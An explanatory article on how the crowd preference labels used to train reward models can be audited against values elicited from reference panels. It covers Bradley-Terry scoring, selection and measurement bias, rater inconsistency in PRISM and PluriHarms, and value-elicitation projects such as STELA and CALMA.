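# Checking crowd preference labels for reward models against independently elicited values

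## Reward models, crowd labels and reference values

A reward model scores an AI assistant's replies. Developers show people two replies to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to give replies that score higher. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most of the people who choose between replies are paid raters working through large batches, and each of their judgments is a crowd label. Developers use these labels as a proxy for what a wider group, such as the assistant's users or a country's public, would want, but the proxy may be poor. One way to check is to ask members of that group, in a separate and slower process, what they value and how they would judge some of the same replies, and then see where the crowd labels differ from their answers.

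Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical rule behind most reward models in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method, RLHF, to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between samples of play. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard procedure in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and language models now make many of the comparisons that once required people.

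### One item, from prompt to reward

A user might ask, for example, whether their country should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult regardless of need. Reply A argues confidently in favour and leaves out the objections, while reply B sets out the main arguments on both sides. The prompt and its two replies make up an item, and a rater picks A or B. Some interfaces instead offer a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B (Anthropic's early work used eight points). According to Lambert, however, developers have commonly reduced such answers to a choice between A and B before training.

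The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry rule connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If replies A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof of this. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

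Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the labels. If 60% of the crowd prefer A to B, and d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss on the item is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as the model shifting its win probabilities until they match the win rates observed among people.

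That figure assumes that the model can fit this one item freely and that the item has many labels. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a pair may have only one label, so the model has to infer the 60% from similar items. Developers can also replace the split vote with the majority choice, A, before training. The data then no longer show that four in ten raters disagreed, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows.

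The next stage of training can enlarge the effect of a seemingly small gap of 0.41. That stage aims to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original assistant. The exact solution multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/β), where d is the gap. With β at 0.1, an assistant that began equally likely to give either reply would end up about 58 times as likely to give A as B. This number is an illustration, since real training only approximates the exact solution and β varies, but it shows why the sign of the gap deserves as much attention as its size.

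Now suppose a carefully chosen panel judges the same two replies and only 40% of its members prefer A. The gap that fits their answers is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Training on the panel's judgments would push the assistant towards the balanced reply as strongly as training on the crowd's labels pushes it towards the one-sided reply.

### Who the raters are, and what anyone records about them

Companies generally buy labels from specialist vendors. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions and the data then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

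Developers have chosen labelers in very different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic's researchers picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, without filtering on agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both accounts are four years old, and developers of leading models have since published less about their training.

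Academic datasets are often more open about their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labelling platform and told them to give their own opinion rather than apply an outside rubric. The median rater made 67 comparisons. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), on image generators, lists all its rules for recruiting raters through the online platform Prolific, including fluency in English, an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, and at least a technical or community college education. The study balanced its sample by gender, ethnicity and age, but this does not make up for the absence of people excluded by the recruitment rules.

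Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that an outside analyst of a typical preference dataset can usually see only the prompt, the replies and the label, often with a time stamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. The dataset usually omits time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater had seen earlier.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers do not always document how they handle differences between labellers. Two later surveys suggest that this is still true. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but papers still often omitted the labellers' training, language proficiency, pay,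 social background and level of agreement. The researchers used a language model to extract these details. Its agreement with their final reading was only moderate, about the same as the agreement between two human readers.

Company practice is harder to see than published research. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque areas. The 2025 edition changed both its indicators and its list of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

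### What a label is supposed to measure

Whether sparse records matter depends on whose judgment the labels are meant to convey. The target population is the group of people whose values the reward model should reflect. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) defines this population mathematically at the outset, as the set of human users "we are interested in". Most developers don't state theirs, so the people the vendor hired become the target population by default.

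Preference labels need not target a population's values. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, as at OpenAI in 2022. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Checking labels against a wider group's values makes sense if the raters are there to report that group's views or to represent it. If they are there to apply company policy, disagreement with the public doesn't mean they did their work badly, though the policy may well be flawed.

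Once there is a target, the errors in crowd labels can be divided into noise and bias. Noise is scatter without a common direction, as when one rater misreads reply B and another clicks the wrong button. Bias is a shift that many labels share, for instance if raters in a hurry tend to reward the more confident reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that independent errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction does not, even when the raters work independently. Their paper also offers a hypothesis about tired or distressed raters, but does not measure it.

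In the basic income example, with 100 independent raters, the crowd's 60% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation) of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 raters, the standard error is about half a point. The extra 9,900 labels make the estimate of the crowd's view more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the panel's 40%. Also, not every disagreement between raters is an error. Those who chose B may value balance more than the others do, and would choose B again if asked again.

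A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same answer, and valid to the extent that it captures what it claims to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how labels can be reliable without being valid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers week after week, and so look highly reliable, while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". If the developer meant something else, neither rater's labels are valid for the purpose. Repeating the question exposes unstable answers but not this problem, which can only be found by asking raters how they understood the question or comparing their labels with a measurement made another way.

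### Checking the labels against a reference

Reference elicitation is such a measurement. In a process separate from the crowd labelling, a defined group of people, the reference panel, works out what it values. It may do this through a representative survey, by drafting written criteria, or through deliberation, which is structured discussion in which people hear information and reasons before they judge. The panel can produce reference values, which are general rules or criteria, and reference judgments, which are its choices or ratings on particular items. One reference value might be that a reply on a contested policy should give the main arguments on each side.

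The reference is a chosen benchmark that nobody knows to be true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model approximates people's preferences and that the true reward is unobserved. A panel's answers are also human judgments, with noise and possibly bias of their own, so preferring them to the crowd's labels requires a specific reason, such as a fairer selection of people, better information or more time to think. It is disputed whether discussion improves judgments or merely changes them. If the panel and the crowd disagree about basic income, that by itself shows only that two groups gave different answers under different procedures.

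The full procedure has five steps.

1. The organisers name the target population, recruit a panel from it and elicit the reference values.
2. The panel and the crowd judge the same items, known as shared items. Since only gaps between replies to the same prompt have a meaning, both groups should see identical pairs.
3. Analysts compare the two sets of judgments and look for patterns. The basic income item alone would settle little. If panel members were drawn at random from people with exactly the crowd's views, a panel of 20 would still give A eight votes or fewer about 6% of the time. A lean towards one-sided replies across many political items would be much harder to put down to luck.
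4. The developers adjust the labels, their weights or the reward model. To match the panel on the basic income item, the gap would have to move by about 0.81, from 0.41 to −0.41.
5. The analysts test the adjusted model on fresh items that played no part in the adjustment. Otherwise a correction that had merely absorbed the accidents of the shared items would look like a success.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Comparing crowd labels with independently elicited values is similar to testing raters against "gold" labels, except that gold labels reflect the developers' own opinions. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, an outside body chosen to be representative writes principles, and a language model applies them to replies. This method elicits values, but it does not by itself measure how far an existing set of crowd labels departs from them.

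Calibration here means measuring how crowd labels differ from reference judgments and adjusting for the difference. In machine learning, the word more often describes predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated in that sense if, among all the pairs where it gives the first reply a 60% chance of winning, the first reply wins about 60% of the time. A reward model can be calibrated to the crowd in this sense and still differ from the reference judgments. Suppose 60% of the crowd chose reply A, but only 40% of the reference panel did. A model that predicts 60% for A matches the crowd, and a test on more labels from the same crowd would show no error. The model would still be 20 percentage points away from the panel and would favor the reply that most of the panel did not choose.

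## Where error enters crowd preference labels

In the basic income example, 60% of the crowd chose reply A, the one-sided case in favour, and only 40% of the panel did. Suppose for now that the panel's figure is right for the target population. The crowd's average is then 20 points too high, and three terms account for the excess:

crowd average = target population's average + selection bias + measurement bias + noise

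Selection bias arises because the raters differ from the target population. Measurement bias is any shift in the raters' answers caused by the interface, instructions or working conditions. Noise is random variation in the answers.

Four averages define selection bias, measurement bias and noise exactly. T is the share of the target population that would choose A under good conditions, meaning enough time, clear instructions and a neutral layout. S is the share of the rating pool that would choose A under the same conditions. M is the share of the pool that would choose A in the long run through the developer's actual interface, and C is the share of the n collected labels that favor A. Selection bias is S − T, measurement bias is M − S and noise is C − M, so adding all three to T gives C.

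If n different raters answer independently, the expected squared error of the crowd's average is

(M − T)² + M(1 − M)/n

Only the second term depends on the number of labels. With T at 0.4 and M at 0.6, the first term is 0.04 however many labels the developer buys. Six people drawn at random from the target population, and asked under good conditions, would do about as well as an unlimited crowd, because their error is all noise and its expected square is 0.4 × 0.6 / 6, which is also 0.04. Seven such people would have a lower expected squared error than a crowd of any size.

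This algebra leaves out some practical difficulties. Extra labels reduce noise less when they come from the same raters. The two biases can cancel. For example, a selection bias of +12 points and a measurement bias of −12 points leave the average correct until the developer changes the interface. Somebody also has to decide which conditions count as good, such as whether people should read the case for and against a policy before they judge a reply about it.

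### Who answered

Few preference datasets record enough about their raters for anyone to estimate selection bias. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. Its raters were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples from the United States and the United Kingdom matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Its data come from late 2023 and cover 21 language models.

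Participants began with a survey. They scored how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on, wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words, and described their values and background. Most then had about six conversations with AI models. Two could be on any topic, two had to be about something important to them, and two had to be about something controversial in their community.

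Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving the participant two replies to rate at each turn. Afterwards, participants said how well the winning reply did on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

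PRISM measures the same person's preferences in two ways, and Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the importance people gave a quality in the survey and their ratings of it after a conversation. This doesn't show that people ignore their own values, because the average stated importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness was between 86 and 89 out of 100, which left little variation to correlate with the later ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may also have weakened the correlations.

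PRISM shows the effects of rater selection more clearly. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of US participants choosing one model for everyone, by highest average rating, and then checked how much other participants liked the choice. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that did slightly better for the sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members. Selection bias can therefore be large for a minority even when it looks harmless in the overall average. Neither this experiment nor any reweighting of PRISM's raters can show the preferences of people who never do online crowdwork.

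### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

Even a representative crowd would give misleading labels if many raters had no opinion to report. Survey researchers have worried about this since the 1960s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) examined a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews, but answers four years apart typically correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlations should have been lower.

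Converse explained this pattern with a deliberately extreme model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and repeat it every time, while the rest have no opinion and pick a side at random. These random answers are now called non-attitudes. On a two-sided question, half of the people who guess will switch sides and half will repeat their answer by chance, so the number without an opinion is twice the number who switch. If 40% of respondents switched, the model would imply that 80% had no opinion.

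Later panels showed similar instability. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to typical policy questions six months apart, when about 30% would have done so by chance. On Converse's assumptions, the share with a real opinion would be between 21% and 36%.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the 1956–1960 panel and rejected the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, because that conclusion wrongly assumes that people whose answers vary over time lack an attitude. Someone who leans 70:30 towards a policy will give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time. The difference matters for preference labels because a developer should discard guesses but average over people with weak leanings.

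Guesses by raters without an opinion can also shrink or reverse the measured preference. If half of all raters guess at random and 80% of the rest prefer A, the observed share for A is 65%. The reward gap that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.62, and collecting more labels won't restore it. Random guesses alone can't turn a minority into a majority, but people without an opinion may not choose evenly. Suppose that 40% of raters have no view on the basic income replies, and that nine in ten of them pick A, the more confident reply. If the remaining raters divide 40:60 against A, its total share is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90%, or 60%, which matches the crowd's figure without any selection bias.

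Other raters form a preference only when asked. The standard reference is Paul Slovic's 1995 paper on the construction of preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues relate it, people build an answer from whatever considerations come to mind rather than consulting a complete ranking in their heads. They may choose option A over option B yet score B higher on a numerical scale. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. If raters of AI replies behave like this, a developer who collects choices and one who collects slider scores could train their assistants in opposite directions.

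A constructed preference may still be worth training on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference in training. They object to variation that depends on wording or presentation order, which a reward model shouldn't learn. A weak preference can be hard to distinguish from this kind of variation. In PRISM, longer replies, numbered lists and closing questions scored higher and refusals scored lower, although such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The scores don't show whether participants valued the extra length or were merely impressed by it.

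### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for such answers in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026). In PluriHarms, American raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing any model's reply. Each prompt received 100 ratings.

Neither dataset was designed as a repeat test, so the researchers searched for prompts that resembled each other. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

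Both figures overstate how often people contradict themselves about the same thing. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the raters scored different text. The PluriHarms comparisons came from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected the scores to differ in four of these. For example, one prompt asked how a school records pupils' grades, and its partner asked more broadly about pupils' personal details. Based on the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction.

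A robustness check in the same paper found a far higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (54.9%). The paper doesn't explain why this pool of pairs is so much larger. It may include different replies to a single prompt, which PRISM's participants were supposed to score differently. The paper also estimates that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. This is close to the rate in the larger pool, so the estimate may have the same problem.

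The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence, because the researchers judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons, 70.8% of score differences were within 15 points and 16.7% exceeded 30. Two of the pairs also show how individual instability relates to the crowd's average:

| Prompts with the same request | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Change in the average score |
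|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 1.1 points |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 14.9 points |

Nearly the same share of raters changed their answers substantially on the app prompts as on the reactor prompts. The changes on the app prompts cancelled out, so the instability behaved like noise. On the reactor prompts, raters mostly shifted in one direction, and a larger crowd would have reproduced the shift. Raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 participants about rewording, but the sample is too small to add much.

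The researchers narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs down to 44 in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores within these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then sorted the pairs by hand, considering the type of content, the reply's quality, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

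| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 from one rater |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

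The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, but they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common any category is among preference labels in general, because it included only cases where the scores had differed. They also report that content type strongly predicted the classification, but content type was one of the criteria they used to classify the cases. Although the paper's main concern is value judgments, only four cases involved contested values, while 26 involved greetings, thanks or factual questions.

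Some of the swings in ratings also have a more mundane explanation. PRISM's participants rated replies next to each other, so the same greeting might be rated 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones. Having every participant choose between the same two replies would avoid this problem.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of that kind, on pairs not chosen for inconsistency. Ten people compared the same replies again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, but instability evidently isn't confined to sliders.

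Repeating a comparison once can't settle the old argument about whether people who change their answers have noisy preferences or no real preference (a "non-attitude"). Ignoring ties, 68% of answers would match if everyone had an 80% chance of choosing their preferred reply each time, or if 36% of people had fixed preferences and the other 64% chose at random.

### Whether inconsistent raters bias the result

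Inconsistency matters more when it skews labels in some directions more than others, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it did so in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater scored prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1.

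Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Across all raters, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't have screened for it during recruitment.

The researchers then simulated small-scale labelling by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority view on whether its harm score was above 50. According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of these majority classifications and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points.

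The details support smaller effects. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, keeping only the more consistent half raises the average by about 6.5 points. The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent raters remained, and another 11 flipped when only the less consistent raters remained. Only the sum of the two, 28 prompts or 18.7%, is close to the headline number.

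It is also unclear what the ratio measures, because it uses no repeated items. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on a theme will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all alike, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be careful judgment. In that case, filtering on the ratio would replace the crowd's average with that of its stricter members, who may be no closer to the target population. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by these measures would produce a better reward model.

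They do answer two other objections, the first being that the raters weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content. General carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but a careful person can still rate an item like "Hello" without thinking. For greetings and thanks, a lapse of attention would look the same in the data as a non-attitude, and in either case it makes sense to drop the label.

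The other objection is that statisticians already have tools for this. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate reliability for each rater, and more elaborate models can add effects for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but argue that the problems need different remedies: removing non-attitudes, asking again where preferences were constructed, and repairing the task where it confused people. They also point out that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, which symmetric noise would not produce. A richer model could absorb this tilt by giving each rater an offset, but the labels alone wouldn't show whether the lenient raters were too lenient or the strict ones too strict.

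### What a majority vote discards

Many developers reduce several labels on an item to the majority choice, which makes a small bias more serious. If 48% of the target population prefers A and bias raises the crowd's share to 52%, the average is off by only four points, but the majority label changes from B to A. Adding raters makes the wrong majority more likely. If 60% of the crowd but only 40% of the population prefers A, five independent raters produce the wrong majority 68% of the time, and 101 raters do so about 98% of the time.

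A majority label also hides close votes. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, instead of the usual three to five. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters were almost evenly split, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. If 40 raters split equally, three picked at random will all agree nearly a quarter of the time, and the dataset will then show no sign of the disagreement.

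Raters may also split along group lines. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, studied ratings of offensive YouTube comments on American news channels. One comment attacked Democrats over abortion and Covid deaths, and its majority label was "offensive". All the independents and 78% of the Republicans agreed with that label, but only 66% of the Democrats did, and Democratic women were evenly divided. An analyst needs the individual votes, not just the majority label, to check whether any group was over- or underrepresented in the crowd and adjust for it.

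### Stable averages can still be wrong

Developers could be reassured that a crowd's average is more stable than individual raters' answers. If 1,000 raters each chose A with a probability of 60%, independently in each round, about 48% of them would change their answer between two rounds, but the share choosing A would stay within a few points of 60%.

Aroyo and colleagues repeated their safety study after four months with 96 raters, only 19 of whom had taken part before. Of those 19, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The paper doesn't report how many answers each of them repeated. There were 990 conversations with 25 questions each, so the most contradictory rater changed at least 13% of their repeated answers, but ten changes might be a trivial share of a rater's answers. The paper also doesn't compare the two pools' averages, so we can't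 tell whether the averages changed.

More recently, *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, directly measured the stability of average preferences within a single round of data collection. It repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.966 when the advertisements were unlabelled and 0.975 when they were labelled, so noise in those averages is evidently small. But both halves came from the same kind of rater using the same interface, so agreement between them can't reveal any selection or measurement bias they would share. Repeating a study with new raters from the same vendors has the same limitation.

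Developers can learn a lot from checks inside the labelling process. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater some items twice, at least 20 items apart. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task at $0.50 a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording some prompts and swapping the order of replies would cost little more and would expose answers that depend on wording or order.

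None of these checks would catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something broader. Interviews with raters, or statistical tests for items that different groups interpret differently, might uncover the misunderstanding, but they would not show what people outside the pool would have chosen or how the raters would have judged with more time and information. For that, developers need answers from other people, a different procedure, or both. If they change the people and the procedure together, the difference from the crowd's average gives only the sum of selection bias and measurement bias. To separate the two, they would also have to put some of the crowd's raters through the new procedure.

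## How reference values are elicited

Some researchers have elicited people's values for AI systems by having small groups discuss sample replies. Others have had large panels propose rules and vote on them, or have asked people to write down what they want from the reply to a particular prompt. Most of this work was meant to produce rules for AI models or to score their replies, and none of the projects described here was designed to audit an existing set of crowd labels. Whether their results could be used for such an audit depends on what participants saw, what they did, and how the researchers used their answers.

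### Small groups that discuss sample replies

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) sought rules for chatbots from communities that AI developers seldom consult. The Google DeepMind team ran eight online discussion groups between December 2022 and March 2023. Of the 44 participants, all living in the United States, 12 took part as women, 12 as Southeast Asians, 11 as African Americans and 9 as Latinos. Each community had two groups, with different people in each.

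Each group discussed between six and ten short conversations between a user and a chatbot. Experts on abuse of minorities, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, first listed hostile themes that each community meets online, such as the portrayal of Latinos as "illegals". The researchers then had a language model, Chinchilla, write both sides of conversations in which a user draws the chatbot into a hurtful remark on the theme. Their instructions used phrases such as "subtly imply" and "well-meaning but" because they wanted replies that people might disagree about. They read hundreds of conversations per theme until they found at least one suitable example, rejecting those that seemed obviously harmless or very toxic.

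In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science doctorate. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it changes its answer and says the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

Participants judged each sample twice. In a survey that took about half an hour, they rated the chatbot's reply on a 7-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their rating. They then joined a 90-minute video discussion, in which a professional moderator asked for their reasons and any further thoughts after hearing the others. The moderator did not ask them to reach agreement. After discussing each sample, they rated it again without seeing anyone else's rating. The first group from each community also named themes that the samples had missed, and the researchers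 used these to choose samples for the second group.

The ratings are reference judgments on particular items, and comparing the two rounds can show how far discussion moved people. The rules came from what participants said. Two researchers separately reviewed their notes and the transcripts, and turned complaints and suggested improvements into draft rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards the user. They kept rules that only one of them had found, then merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38.

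Four experts checked whether the rules were faithful to participants' remarks. A separate review covered law, human rights and safety practice, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect only participants' views.

The list of rules omits several kinds of information from the discussion. Praise for a reply did not produce a rule, so the list covers what people disliked more fully than what they liked. It also doesn't record how many people wanted a rule or how much they cared about it. The Latino, women's and Southeast Asian groups all raised rules about unfounded assumptions, but the merged rule counts once, the same as a rule that only one community raised.

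One of the 38 rules, which applies directly to the basic income example, requires the chatbot to give multiple perspectives on political issues but to note clearly if one side has a much stronger factual basis. Most readers would think this favours reply B, which gives both sides. Someone who thought the evidence for a basic income was overwhelming could still cite the rule to defend reply A. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that raters may find such rules hard to interpret.

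### How STELA's rules differ from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 STELA rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude models, DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow, and Meta's Llama 2. Two researchers sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The STELA rules received 47 category assignments, or codes, and the percentages below are shares of those codes.

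| Category | STELA (47 codes) | Claude (82) | Sparrow (24) | Llama 2 (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations from the samples, so participants had little reason to ask for rules about threats or violence. Many of the remaining samples dealt with how a chatbot talks about social groups, which invites comments on fairness. The results therefore don't show that the four communities care twice as much about impartiality as about harm.

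How entries are counted also matters. STELA's researchers merged their duplicates, but Anthropic's list is repetitive and uses the word "harmless" six times, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI*. In a count of entries, one broad ban on harmful content would carry less weight than several narrow versions of it, even if it did more to change a model's behaviour.

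The boundaries between categories are also blurred. The paper's example of an impartiality rule forbids prejudice towards people of a particular race, culture or religion. Anthropic's list includes an instruction to choose the reply that discriminates least by language, religion or political opinion, yet the list's impartiality share is zero, so the researchers must have put this instruction under other headings.

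The differences between communities are based on very few rules. Impartiality accounted for five of the codes from the Latino groups (23.8%) and three of those from the women's groups (14.3%). The individual rules are more informative than these shares. For instance, Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. A developer could check whether its crowd workers preferred replies that break either rule.

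### Groups that choose their own dimensions

STELA's researchers chose the conversations and wrote the rules. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to give participants more control over both. They tested their process on an AI history tutor for high school students, with 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India, all paid $17 an hour.

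Participants first learned to label text, using examples from an unrelated subject so that the training wouldn't suggest answers. They then talked to the tutor about whatever history they liked. MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, among other topics, while Indian participants asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Next, they labelled passages from their own conversations and from a small shared set with any value they saw, and sorted the labels into groups. The MIT students' labels for one passage about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint".

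Six of the MIT students and 12 of the Indian participants then met in separate groups to agree on which qualities mattered most and to define them. The MIT group settled on six and the Indian group on 11. Both wanted the tutor to give sources, show empathy and adjust the complexity of its answers. The MIT group also wanted it to admit the limits of its information. The Indian group wanted teachers to be able to switch between schools of historical thought, and wanted the tutor to challenge questions with false premises.

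Both groups often used the label "bias", but discussion showed that Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. A word count would have missed this difference. The same problem arises when a rater reads "helpful" as "informative", except that here the participants could explain what they meant.

A dimension is less specific than a rule. If a panel says that complexity matters, a developer knows what to measure but not whether the simpler of two replies is better. The MIT group's definition of geographic breadth leaves open whether the tutor should stick to history relevant to the user's location or give a global picture. Someone would have to settle that before using the dimension to judge crowd labels.

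Soni and colleagues still influenced the labels. Early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", so the researchers changed the training until the labels described values. Technical problems cut into the Indian group's discussion, and some members said afterwards that they had needed more time to reach agreement. The researchers did not select either group to represent a wider population, and men were overrepresented in both.

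### Large panels that propose and vote

Huang and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, collected rules from a much larger panel and announced their first results in October 2023. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's system could not track race.

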